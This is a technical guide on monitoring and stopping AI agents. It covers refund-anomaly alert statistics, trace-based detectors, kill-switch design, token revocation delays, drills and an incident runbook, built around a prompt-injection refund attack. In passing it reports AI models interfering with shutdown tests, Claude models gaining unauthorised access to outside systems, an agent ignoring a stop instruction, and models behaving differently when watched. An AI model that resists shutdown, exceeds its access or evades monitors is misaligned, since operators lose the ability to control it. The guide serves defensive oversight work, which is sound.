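The threshold of 6 is based on how often normal refunds would reach it by chance. The support agent issues about 300 refunds a day, an average (λ) of 1.04 in each of the day's 288 five-minute periods. If refunds arrive independently and at a constant rate, the number per period follows a Poisson distribution, where the probability of exactly k refunds is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. Subtracting the probabilities of 0 to 5 refunds from 1 gives a probability of 0.00073 for 6 or more. Over 288 periods, that makes 0.21 false alarms a day, or about one every five days.

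If the software instead checks a rolling window at every refund, the alarm goes off whenever a refund arrives with exactly five others in the preceding five minutes. That happens about 300 × 0.0036, or 1.1, times a day.

| Threshold | False alarms with fixed five-minute periods | False alarms with a rolling window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 a day | 5 a day |
| 6 | One every 5 days | 1.1 a day |
| 7 | One every 32 days | One every 5 days |
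| 8 | One every 8 months | One every 5 weeks |

A rolling window with a threshold of 7 therefore produces about as many false alarms as fixed periods with a threshold of 6, and would detect the attack in 21 seconds. The rolling window is the better choice if the company's software supports it.

One false alarm every five days is about 73 a year. If the company suffers one real attack a year, nearly 99% of the alarms will be false. That is tolerable if each takes ten minutes to check, or about 12 hours a year. However, people who have dismissed dozens of false alarms may also dismiss the real one, so each alert should include the refunds and tickets that triggered it.

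A patient attacker could stay near the normal rate by adding one refund every five minutes. This would cost the company about $27,000 a day and set off the fixed-period alert only about five times. A second alert on the daily total would help, because under the Poisson model a normal total of 300 refunds has a standard deviation of only about 17. An alert set at 360 would almost never fire by chance, and this attack would trigger it in under 15 hours.

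The assumption of independence fails when one event leads many customers to ask for refunds. Suppose a product outage raises the rate to 10 refunds per five minutes for two hours. The alert would fire in about 22 of the 24 periods, although the agent is working correctly. Staff will be tempted to mute it, which would give an attacker two unmonitored hours. Raising the threshold temporarily and leaving the hard limit in place would be safer. If the refund tool counted in fixed periods, the hard limit of 20 would have about an 8% chance of stopping it at some point during the outage.

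The rate also varies over the day. If 80% of refunds fall within ten daytime hours, the daytime average is 2 per period, and a threshold of 6 would produce about two false alarms a day. A daytime threshold of 8 would reduce this to about one every eight days.

Past data can show whether the simple model is good enough. In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean, so if the variance of the company's five-minute counts is three times their mean, false alarms will be much more frequent than the rates in the table. Running the proposed rule over the last 90 days of refunds is a more direct test, as long as somebody first checks those days for undetected attacks.

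### Loops and runaway costs

Model spending is the right signal for an agent that is stuck. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), describe cycles in which an agent keeps making new plans and calling the same tools or other agents. They class these cycles as silent failures, which produce no error message but can quickly use a lot of tokens, computing and time.

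Cases of runaway bills with figures an outsider can check are hard to find, so the size of the risk has to be estimated. One support run that repeats a lookup 20 times a minute costs $80 an hour at the average price per call. If nobody stopped it for a day, it would add $1,920 to a normal bill of $800.

The average price understates the cost of a long loop, because each call sends the model more text than the last. As an extreme case, suppose each call adds the same amount of text and its price is proportional to the total text so far. The six calls for an ordinary ticket then cost 21 units (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6), so one unit is about $0.019. A run of 100 calls costs 5,050 units, or about $96, compared with $6.67 at the average price. Discounts for text the provider has already processed, which OpenTelemetry records in separate fields, would reduce the difference.

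Limits on each run prevent most of this cost. At the average price, the limit of 40 calls would end the loop after two minutes and $2.67. At the rising price, the run would reach the $5 limit on its 23rd call. Neither limit requires the software to recognise a loop, so both work even when the repeated calls differ slightly.

### How well anomaly detectors work on traces

Counters catch only the failures that someone thought to count. Researchers have also tested detectors that learn what normal traces look like and flag traces that differ. They usually report AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

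The tests closest to the support agent come from Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Their agents served simulated airline and retail customers, and the final state of the database determined whether each run had succeeded. Most of the failures were silent, with the agent giving up or handing over the task in a fluent reply. On 660 runs, the signals performed as follows:

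| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activity inside the agent's model | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated cycles | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.551 |
| A second language model's judgement | 0.433 |

A company that rents a hosted model normally can't see the activity inside it, so the best signal available to it in the table is the number of steps. Counting steps also takes among the least compute of the methods listed, but it scored 0.769 on airline tasks and only 0.585 on retail ones. The second model, acting as a judge, labelled 99% of the runs as failures. Only one mid-sized model was tested, with one prompt, and a stronger judge might do better. However, Naagarajan and Streif cite another study that tried five judges with five prompting strategies, and no combination scored above 0.65.

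Detectors catch agents' errors considerably better when they learn from labelled examples of past errors. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detectors on groups of agents solving puzzles. The best detector trained on labelled errors scored 0.88, and the best one trained only on normal actions scored 0.70. Language models given no examples scored between 0.54 and 0.60 and cost about a hundred times as much to run as conventional detectors. The errors were ordinary mistakes with no attacker involved, so the scores may not carry over to prompt injection.

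Ma and colleagues also found that some detectors' scores varied by almost 0.38 depending on which model ran the agents. A working detector may therefore fail after a model update, even if the new model passes all its tests, so the company should retest its detectors as part of the change.

Access to the content of tool calls makes the largest difference in detecting attacks. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on sessions in which an attacker had altered the inputs or outputs of tools. One detector scored 0.640 when it could see only tool names, response lengths and a coded value for the arguments, and 0.917 when it could read the arguments and responses. The gap is a measure of how much detection can suffer when confidentiality rules out full logs. Zavrak notes that a company that can't inspect the content may be left with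 the weaker version.

Zavrak's results also show how much a test's design can inflate a detector's score. The version without content scored 0.898 when the same tasks occurred in both the training data and the test, partly because it had learned to recognise the tasks. Even with content, the detector caught only 37% of attacks that changed only the inputs, in a small sample of 57. A bad refund with a plausible amount and payment number might look much like these attacks.

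Rare events cause the same problem here as with the refund alert, on a larger scale. Zavrak's best detector on the main dataset caught 92.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.1% of normal sessions. At 2,000 tickets a day, that would mean about 142 false alarms daily. If one ticket a day contained a real attack, only about 1 flag in 150 would be correct. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same method caught 64% and wrongly flagged 27%. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such scores to rank runs for human review. The head of support could read the 20 highest-scoring tickets each day, plus a few random ones to estimate what the detector misses.

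When an agent does only one kind of work, engineers can also use simpler checks on the order of its steps. *TraceAegis* (2025) identifies stable groups of steps in an agent's work and verifies that each new run meets the conditions for them. Zavrak reports an F1 score above 0.94 for this method, a measure that combines missed and false detections, but notes that it needs labelled templates for every scenario. For the support agent, engineers could write the most important condition by hand: the agent must look up a payment before refunding it in the same run.

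These detectors all examine behaviour, and a capable model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is monitoring it.

### A late detection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case where the records existed but nobody had examined them closely enough. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. The earliest incidents dated to April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and had identified all three cases by the next day. The review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents.

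The earliest incidents went unnoticed for roughly 12 to 16 weeks, but Anthropic found them in about a day once it looked. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left access open, and neither knew. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections before the tests began and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

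An alert on unapproved destinations works well here. Because the environment should have no outside connections, the company can set the threshold at one without the trade-off that complicates the refund alert. The monitor has to observe the network itself, because the people who wrote the test instructions believed there was no access.

*Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three affected organisations didn't notice either. Anthropic had been able to reach only those two, so the third may not have noticed. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, writing for organisations that deploy agents, cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, but considers the risk no longer hypothetical. The tests ran without the monitoring that Anthropic normally applies to its released models, so the delay isn't a fair estimate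 of detection time in an ordinary deployment.

The delay matters for how long a company should keep its traces. If Anthropic had deleted the text of its test runs after 30 days, the April transcripts would have been gone before the review began.

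## How does a kill switch stop an agent, and how fast?

No current SOC 2 criterion mentions a kill switch, which is a mechanism outside the agent that stops it from acting. Companies adopt one to meet the containment part of CC7.4. The points of focus in the *Trust Services Criteria* call for the company to assign roles and decide on an appropriate response time, but they don't suggest a specific one.

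A1.3 requires the company to test its procedures for recovering the system, which is a later stage than stopping the agent. It applies only to reports that include availability. CC7.5 applies to every report, and one of its points of focus also calls for periodic tests of the incident-recovery plan. A company could meet both by practising a restart without measuring how quickly it can stop the agent.

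Some frameworks outside SOC 2 do list a kill switch as a control. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* describes a framework of 37 principles that includes an "Agent Kill Switch" control alongside sandboxing and limits on an agent's rate and scope. A company that wants customers to see its kill switch in a SOC 2 report can add it to its own list of controls, with a time limit for stopping the agent that the auditor can test.

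### Levels of stopping

A narrow stop does less harm to customers than a wide one, but it leaves more running.

| Level | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one run | Further calls for one ticket | Other runs, including any that read the same planted text |
| Disable one tool | Every call to that tool, from any run | The agent's other tools; it may still promise customers refunds it can't issue |
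| Revoke the agent's credentials | New tokens, and old ones wherever the receiving system checks for revocation | Calls with tokens that haven't expired; calls with any other credential the agent has found |
| Block network access | New connections from the agent's machines | Work on local files; requests that other systems have already accepted |
| Stop the processes | The loop software on those machines | Queued jobs; agents on other machines; a supervisor program that restarts whatever stops |
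| Halt all agents | Every agent on the company's list | Agents missing from the list; ordinary software that acts on the agents' earlier output |

Disabling the refund tool is the best first step in the 14:00 refund attack. It ends the loss no matter which tickets or help pages carry the planted instruction, and the agent can keep answering ordinary questions. If the agent were instead copying customers' records into its replies, the company would need to disable the reply tool and block the network.

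In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the agent must not be able to change or bypass the switch. The support agent's credential can't change the switch's settings, restart processes or issue tokens. The tools check the switch in code, without relying on the model. A message telling the agent to stop is just another instruction, and the model may ignore it, as SaaStr's agent did.

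### What carries on after the stop

The refund tool might place refunds in a queue instead of paying them itself. A second program with its own credential then pays them later, and it will keep paying after the agent has stopped, so the kill switch has to pause the queue too. Holding refunds for a few hours before payment also lets the company cancel every bad refund still in the queue.

An agent may also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. If each has its own process and token, stopping the original agent leaves the sub-agents running. The software can prevent this by recording the original run's ID on every sub-agent and checking that the original run is still active before each tool call. It should also block new sub-agents from starting while the run is paused.

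Stopping an agent can't recall a request that another system has already accepted. Once the payment provider has paid a refund or the mail server has delivered a reply, the company has to correct the result as part of recovery. If the software times out while waiting for the provider, it may have no record of whether a payment went through. Retrying after the restart could then refund the customer twice, so each request needs a unique number that lets the provider recognise a repeat.

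Investigators will want the run's text, the queue, the stored notes and the contents of the machine's memory, and some of this disappears when the process ends. The company should first stop the harmful calls, then copy this material, then end the process. In the refund attack, spending ten minutes on copies before disabling the tool would cost $19,000. The copies contain customers' data, so they need the same restrictions as the full traces.

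### The delay and its cost

The total delay runs from the first harmful action to the last one:

delay = detection + decision + time until the stop takes effect

Suppose the company has the refund alert that runs every five minutes but no hard limit on the number of refunds. The attack starts at 14:00 and the alert fires at 14:05. The engineer on duty reads a few tickets and revokes the agent's credential at 14:10. The agent can't get a new token after that, but one issued just before 14:10 works until 14:25. At 20 refunds a minute, the agent issues 500 refunds of $95 each in those 25 minutes, and the company loses $47,500.

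The last term is the largest because many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, and don't check with the issuing server whether it has been revoked. If the refund tool checks each call against a list of revoked tokens, the first call after 14:10 fails. The delay falls to ten minutes, and the loss falls to 200 refunds, or $19,000.

The 25 minutes is a worst case. A token halfway through its life at 14:10 would expire seven and a half minutes later, for a loss of $33,250. An attack spread over many tickets would also slow down as runs ended, because new tickets couldn't get tokens.

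Many tokens last longer than 15 minutes. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) gives a lifetime of 60 or 90 minutes for ordinary access tokens from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Wong (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, writes that access to Azure DevOps could traditionally continue for up to an hour after someone disabled the account. The table applies these lifetimes to the refund attack.

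| Method | Detection | Decision | Until the stop takes effect | Refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the credential, 90-minute tokens | 5 min | 5 min | 90 min | 2,000 | $190,000 |
| Revoke the credential, 60-minute tokens | 5 min | 5 min | 60 min | 1,400 | $133,000 |
| Revoke the credential, 15-minute tokens | 5 min | 5 min | 15 min | 500 | $47,500 |
| Check every call against a revocation list | 5 min | 5 min | Near zero | 200 | $19,000 |
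| Disable the refund tool automatically at 7 refunds in a rolling five minutes | 21 sec | None | Near zero | 7 | $665 |

Some tokens have very long lifetimes. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security When Authorization Outlives Intent* describes a token theft that exposed more than 700 organisations. Many of the tokens were months old but still worked, so the thieves' activity looked like normal automation. The article reports that 51% of organisations have no formal process for revoking such credentials. For them, the last term of the sum could be very long, because perhaps nobody knows which credentials to revoke.

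Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) compares several ways for systems to learn that a token has been revoked. A receiving system can ask the issuing server about the token's status, which is called introspection. An internet draft proposed a list of revoked tokens that systems could poll, but the draft expired without becoming a standard. In Microsoft's approach, the issuing server and the receiving systems notify each other of events, such as an account being disabled.

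The software company doesn't need a standard for its own refund tool, because its engineers write both the tool and the list. The tool should hold the payment provider's key and never pass it to the agent. Otherwise, code that the agent runs could call the provider directly and bypass the check. Keeping a local copy of the list makes the check faster but delays revocation. If the tool refreshes its copy once a minute, the agent could issue another 20 refunds, worth $1,900, before the revocation takes effect.

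With the revocation list in place, detecting the failure and deciding to stop the agent account for nearly all of the delay. At night, the engineer on call may take 30 minutes to wake up, sign in and understand the alert, which would raise the loss from $19,000 to $66,500. A switch that a person must trigger is too slow to stop the fastest failures, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

### Microsoft's controls for stopping agents

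Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how an administrator can stop an agent that signs in through Entra ID by disabling its identity. The agent then gets no new tokens, but its identity and metadata stay in the directory, where investigators can examine them. Administrators can also select several identities and disable them together.

An administrator can also disable a blueprint, the template behind a group of agent identities. According to documentation from Rencore, which makes governance software for Microsoft's cloud, disabling a blueprint's principal (its account in the company's directory) stops every identity that shares it. This is convenient when one fault affects them all, but it also stops any unrelated agents the company has built from the same blueprint.

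The broadest way to stop agents is through Conditional Access, Entra's system of sign-in rules. One policy blocks tokens for all agent identities in the organisation, a second blocks agents that act through user accounts, and a third blocks people from signing in to agents. These policies require a paid licence. In the setup Microsoft describes, the administrator first creates each policy in report-only mode, which shows what the policy would have blocked but lets everything through. This is sensible preparation, but if the administrator starts it during an attack, nothing is stopped until somebody enforces the policy. The company should therefore create and test the policies in advance, so that in an attack the administrator only has to enforce them.

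A policy for "all agent identities" may also miss some agents. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's tools for building agents, might have registered agents as ordinary applications without agent identities. A company using these tools has to find and disable such agents separately. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities may lead teams to build agents as ordinary applications, which would make them harder to recognise later.

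These controls prevent the agent from getting new tokens. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation can cut off tokens the agent already has by letting a service reject them before they expire. The version for software accounts, described in Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, responds when an administrator disables or deletes an account, or when Microsoft's detection rates the account as high risk. An administrator who suspects an application can also mark it as compromised with a single command, as Office 365 IT Pros explain.

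The version for software accounts works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and only if the application's developers opt in. It doesn't cover managed identities, which are accounts whose credentials Microsoft handles for the customer. The feature could help with an agent that reads staff mailboxes through Graph, but it would not stop the support agent's refunds, which go to a payment provider.

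Revocation can take time even where it works. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* reports a delay of up to 15 minutes before an event reaches the service, which is as long as the support agent's tokens last. Tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours because Microsoft now relies on events rather than a short expiry to end access. If an event never arrives, access could last much longer than with an ordinary token. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) finds the feature's actual coverage of user activity "considerably less rosy" than Microsoft's account of it.

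A coding agent may depend on GitHub credentials. According to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026), emergency actions used to apply to all of a user's credentials at once, but administrators can now revoke one type. If the agent signs in with a personal access token, the company can revoke those tokens and leave engineers' SSH keys working. Any other program that uses a personal access token could also lose access, which is a reason to record what each credential is for.

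### Who may trigger the switch

Stopping the agent should require less authority than restarting it. In the example, anyone on the support shift can pause a run or disable the refund tool, and the engineer on duty can halt every agent without asking a manager. The engineer and the head of support must both agree to a restart, because by then there is time to check the cause.

Everyone on the shift can stop an agent without an administrator's account if they have a button that performs one approved action and records who pressed it. This is safer than giving them all administrator rights. In Entra, disabling an agent requires at least the Agent ID Administrator role, which also allows people to create agents. Microsoft therefore advises companies that want to prevent the creation of agents to remove that role from people.

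The company can also let software trigger the switch, which removes the decision time but means that false alarms stop legitimate work. With a threshold of 7 refunds in a rolling five minutes, the refund alert produces about 73 false alarms a year. If each one disables the refund tool for the ten minutes it takes someone to check, the tool is off for about 12 hours a year, and about 150 ordinary refunds arrive up to ten minutes late. Automatic stopping is worth it here because a single real attack costs $9,500 for every five minutes that a person spends deciding.

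Halting the whole agent on each false alarm would delay about 1,000 tickets a year and add little protection against this attack. The automatic stop should therefore cover only what the alert covers. An alert on refunds should disable the refund tool, and an alert on one run should pause that run.

These figures assume someone is available to check. If a false alarm goes off at 01:00 and nobody looks until 08:00, nearly 90 refunds could be waiting at the average rate. A false alarm during a product outage is worse, because it would stop refunds just when customers were asking for them. Any temporary rise in the alert threshold should therefore apply to the automatic stop too.

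Attackers can also abuse an automatic stop. Seven customers who ask for genuine refunds at the same time could disable the tool for everyone else, and do it again an hour later. If a few accounts keep causing the stop, the company can send their tickets to staff and restore the tool for other customers.

### Falling back to a safe mode

A complete stop protects against more kinds of failure, but the agent's 2,000 daily tickets still need answers. If each ticket takes a person six minutes, a day's tickets take 200 hours, or 25 people working eight hours each. Few companies that use an agent keep that many people free. A long stop could therefore make the company miss its promised response times, even if it prevents further refunds.

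A safe mode keeps the useful parts of the agent running with fewer powers. The support company might use three:

- With refunds off, the agent answers questions and passes any ticket that may need a refund to staff.
- With replies off as well, the agent only drafts answers, and staff read each one before they send it.
- With the agent off, customers get an automatic acknowledgement and staff handle urgent tickets first.

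The first mode suits the refund attack and leaves staff with about 300 refund tickets a day, or 30 hours of work at six minutes each. It would be a poor choice if the agent were disclosing customers' data, because the agent could still do so in its replies. In draft mode, a person checks each reply before it goes to the customer, but that person may miss a bad draft among hundreds of good ones. If nobody knows what the fault is, the company should turn the agent off.

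The software also has to leave each ticket in a state that staff can understand. If it stops a run between the refund and the reply, the customer either has the money with no explanation or may be expecting a refund that nobody has issued, depending on which step came first. The software should let a harmless step finish where possible, then record on the ticket which calls succeeded and pass it to a person.

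### When the switch itself fails

A kill switch that tools check before every call is another service that can fail. If the refund tool can't reach the revocation list, it can either refuse the refund or issue it without a check. If it issued refunds unchecked, the kill switch wouldn't stop them while the list was down. Refusing them would cause fairly little disruption. If the list were unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month, the tool would refuse about nine refunds a month, which it could retry later.

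Not every tool needs such a strict rule. A tool that searches the public help pages can do little damage, so it could use its last copy of the list for a few minutes.

The company also needs a second way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the first. In the example, two people can sign in to the payment provider and revoke the refund tool's key. This also stops staff refunds if they use the same key, so it is a last resort. The two accounts shouldn't depend on the company's usual sign-in service, since an outage there could lock everybody out of both the switch and the backup. The instructions should also be available outside the internal network.

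### A drill

Only a drill shows whether all these parts work together. The company can run one in the test copy of the support agent, with the refund tool connected to the payment provider's test mode:

1. An engineer starts a run that issues a small test refund every three seconds, the same rate as in the attack, and notes the time. The person on duty knows that a drill will take place that week but not when.
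2. The alert fires. The person on duty decides what to do and triggers the switch, following the same steps as in a real incident.
3. The engineer records when the alert fired, when the person triggered the switch and when the last refund succeeded. The last time comes from the payment provider's list, because the switch's own screen shows only that somebody pressed it.
4. For at least 20 minutes, longer than any token lasts, the engineer keeps trying to issue refunds with an old token, a new token request, a sub-agent and a job already in the queue. Every attempt should fail.
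5. The team restores the service, releases the legitimate jobs and checks that no customer in the test received two refunds.

The refunds are three seconds apart, so the last successful one shows when the stop took effect to within about three seconds. The company compares each part of the delay with its target. If detection took five minutes and the stop took two seconds, a faster switch would shorten the delay by at most two seconds.

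A drill is most likely to find a hidden fault at step 4. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes an undated test in which a general access policy turned off continuous access evaluation, so new sessions received ordinary tokens that lasted a little over an hour. The application still signalled that it supported the feature, so an engineer who checked only the application's settings would have expected almost immediate revocation.

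The point of focus under CC7.5 adds scenarios based on likely threats and considers the possible absence of key people. The company might run one drill with the usual engineer away and another with the revocation list offline. It should repeat the basic drill every quarter and after any change to the tools, tokens or switch, and keep the recorded times for the auditor.

A test copy can differ from production, often in small settings such as token lifetimes. After a drill succeeds on the test copy, the company should therefore disable the production refund tool for a minute or two at a quiet hour and confirm that a refund to one of its own accounts fails. Refunds average one every 4.8 minutes, so this would probably not delay any customer.

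### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

European law comes closer than SOC 2 to requiring a kill switch, though only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems so that overseers can intervene or interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to watch for anomalies and override or reverse the system's output, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

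These rules don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that a regulation postponed it, entering into force on 27 July 2026.

The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses in Annex III. The list probably covers an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that answers support tickets and issues small refunds.

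For an agent covered by the Act, Article 14 sets no time limit for stopping, and neither does CC7.4, but Article 14 does require the agent to stop in a safe state. Cutting the power halfway through a transaction might therefore contain an incident under CC7.4 but fail to comply with the Act. Article 14 also applies when there is no security incident. Its purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so the overseer of a recruitment agent must be able to stop the agent for treating applicants unfairly, even if nobody has attacked it and no data has leaked.

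## What do the incident runbook and the blameless postmortem contain?

An incident runbook lists the steps staff follow when an agent does something harmful, and a postmortem is the review they write afterwards. SOC 2 criterion CC7.3 covers deciding whether a security event is an incident, CC7.4 covers responding to it, and CC7.5 covers recovering from it. The *Trust Services Criteria* lists finding the root cause and making changes to prevent a recurrence among the points of focus for CC7.5, so a good postmortem helps meet that criterion.

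*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It leaves out the detailed instructions of the 2012 edition because the details now change too often for a single document. A company can use it to check its runbook for gaps, but has to write the steps itself. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, adds roles, evidence lists and sample playbooks for AI systems.

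### From an alert to an incident

Nelson and colleagues define an event as anything observable that involves computing, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers or is about to endanger information or systems, or that violates a law or security policy. For example, it is an event when the support agent looks up a payment, and an incident when it refunds 100 payments because of a planted instruction.

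An agent's mistakes don't always fit the definition. Suppose a badly worded prompt makes the support agent refund customers who aren't owed anything. Nobody has attacked the system, and the agent may not have broken any security policy. The Coalition for Secure AI has a broader list that includes agents taking unexpected actions, such as closing a curtain when somebody says "thanks". The broader approach is more practical because the engineer who receives an alert rarely knows the cause. In the example, the company declares an incident whenever the agent's actions break its policy or the refund rules and affect a customer, money or data.

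The runbook has three levels of severity:

- Severity 1 means that the harm is continuing, or that the agent has disclosed a customer's data to someone else. The engineer on duty acts immediately and calls in the others.
- Severity 2 means that the harm has stopped but somebody has to correct the results. Staff start the same day.
- Severity 3 means that a limit blocked the attempt. An engineer reads the traces the next working day.

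Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive. They suggest several factors for setting priorities, including recoverability, which is especially useful for agents. An error in an unsent draft takes a few minutes to fix, but the company may never recover the money from a wrong refund. Under the runbook, an engineer who can't tell which level applies chooses the higher one and lowers it later.

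### The runbook for wrong refunds

The company adopted the runbook below after the 14:00 attack. In the older version, the engineer's first step was to revoke the agent's credential, which let refunds continue until 14:25 and cost $47,500.

1. The engineer on duty opens an incident record, becomes the incident lead and sets the severity to 1.
2. The lead disables the refund tool, pauses the payment queue, and watches the payment provider's list until no new refund has appeared for two minutes.
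3. A second engineer copies the evidence.
4. The second engineer compares the provider's list with the traces and lists every affected customer.
5. The lead finds the cause and removes it.
6. The head of support decides what to do about the money, and staff write to each affected customer.
7. The company's lawyer decides who else the company must tell, and by when.
8. The lead and the head of support restore the agent in stages.
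9. The lead closes the record and names one person to write the postmortem.

In a small company, one person can take on two of these roles, but the lead shouldn't also copy the evidence, because the lead has to keep track of the whole response.

In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample table of responsibilities, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and legal staff advise. This works for a slow incident, but in the refund attack, five minutes spent waiting for a lawyer would cost $9,500, so the runbook has the lead act first and inform the lawyer afterwards. Nelson and colleagues recommend that the incident policy specify which roles may shut systems down, which settles authority beforehand.

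### Saving evidence and finding the affected customers

The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containment. Doing so here would cause a harmful delay, and disabling a tool doesn't delete anything. The advice is sound for another measure on the coalition's list, resetting an agent's memory and purging its conversation history. If the planted text was in the memory or history, a reset would destroy the best evidence of the attack.

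Because a model's answers vary, as the coalition notes, investigators can't reconstruct what happened by running the agent again. They need the original outputs, the system prompt, the settings and the records of tool calls. In the example, the engineer saves:

- the full traces from 13:00 to 14:25, including an hour of normal work for comparison
- the baseline configuration file and the name of the model release that answered
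- the help pages as they stood at 14:00, with the agent's stored notes
- the payment provider's list of refunds
- the list of tokens issued, with their expiry times

The engineer also records who made each copy and when. Nelson and colleagues warn that incident records can contain details of vulnerabilities and of people's conduct, so only authorised staff should have access.

The provider's list shows 502 refunds between 14:00 and 14:25, which the traces link to 14 tickets. Two were correct, and the other 500 followed an instruction in a comment on a billing help page. The affected customers averaged about 36 wrong refunds each, mostly of old monthly payments.

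Nelson and colleagues caution that an incident can continue unnoticed elsewhere if responders don't look properly for other targets. After checking the refunds, the engineer therefore searches the other help pages and the stored notes for the same text, then reads every reply from the 14 runs. In the example, no reply contains another customer's data, which affects whom the company has to notify.

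### How the first questions differ by cause

Many wrong refunds can have quite different causes, and the first action depends on which one is at work.

| Cause | First question | Where to look | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | What text did all the bad runs read? | Full text of the traces | Disable the tool that the text tells the agent to use |
| Faulty change | What changed between the last good run and the first bad one? | Baseline version number in each trace | Disable the affected tool, then restore the previous baseline |
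| Leaked credential | Which refunds have no matching trace? | Payment provider's list beside the traces | Revoke the leaked key |
| Runaway loop | Did the repeated calls change anything outside the agent? | Arguments and results of those calls | Pause the run |

The engineer can start by comparing the traces with the provider's list of refunds. If some refunds on the list have no trace, somebody may be using the key without the agent, in which case stopping the agent would have no effect. The tracing could also have failed, so the engineer checks that too. If every refund has a trace and the trouble began with a new baseline version, a faulty change is the likely cause.

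An agent that loops by looking up the same payment 100 times may do no harm beyond wasting money on the model. The lead can usually treat this as severity 2 once the run has stopped. A loop that sends the same reply 100 times also bothers a customer.

The response in the Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbook for prompt injection depends on the source of the hostile text. If a user typed the text, the playbook suspends the session. If the text was in a retrieved document, it filters or removes the document, then alerts the security team. This would not be enough for the refund attack, because runs that had already read the comment would keep issuing refunds after an engineer deleted it. The playbook also ends once someone has logged the incident, so a company that copied it would need to add steps for finding affected customers and correcting results.

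### Reversing the refunds and restoring the agent

Staff first cancel any wrong refunds still in the queue. For the rest, the company has to ask customers to return the money or accept the loss. Charging their cards again without permission could lead to disputes and might break the contract. One of the 14 customers may have posted the comment, but the others did nothing wrong, and the agent may have told some of them that the money was theirs. A staff member should therefore write the correction. The two correct refunds should stand.

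Before restoring the agent's refund tool, an engineer runs the saved comment through the test copy 50 times. The agent might still follow the comment's instruction in some runs, so the test passes if the refund tool enforces its limits every time.

The company then restores refunds in stages. At first the agent only answers questions, while staff handle refunds. Next it handles refunds on 5% of tickets, or about 15 refunds a day, and staff check every one. If all 15 are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The next stage covers 25% of tickets for two days, or about 150 refunds. If none is wrong, the upper limit falls to about 2%, which would still mean up to six wrong refunds a day at full volume. The lead and the head of support decide whether that is acceptable.

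Nelson and colleagues recommend verifying restored systems before use and monitoring them afterwards. The support agent's refund alert can stay at a lower threshold for the first week, though this will cause more false alarms.

### Telling customers and authorities

The company writes to the 14 customers the same day. Whether it has to tell anyone else depends on its contracts and on the law. Some contracts require notice of any security incident, even if no data has leaked. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that all 50 US states have their own breach notification laws and that the EU has several sets of rules with strict deadlines. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, generally gives a company 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator. The refund attack probably doesn't trigger such laws, because nobody saw data they shouldn't have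 seen. The laws could apply if the agent had copied one customer's record into a reply to another.

In April 2026, FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, proposed incident-reporting deadlines that depend on severity (Mondaq, *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment On Overhaul To Incident Communications Procedures*, 2026). Its existing rule required providers to report every incident within one hour. Under the proposal, a provider in the highest class would have 15 minutes to report a catastrophic incident, while the lowest classes would have between six hours and one business day. The time would start when the provider finished evaluating the incident, so a slow evaluation would postpone the deadline. To prevent that, a company's runbook should limit the time for evaluation, perhaps to 30 minutes.

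An incident may be discovered and disclosed long after the harm occurs. OpenAI's access to an Australian Medicare portal took place on 18 June 2026. The company learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. OpenAI had known for between 10 and 40 of those days, depending on when in August it found out. Faster notification could have removed only that part of the delay, because the rest was a failure of detection.

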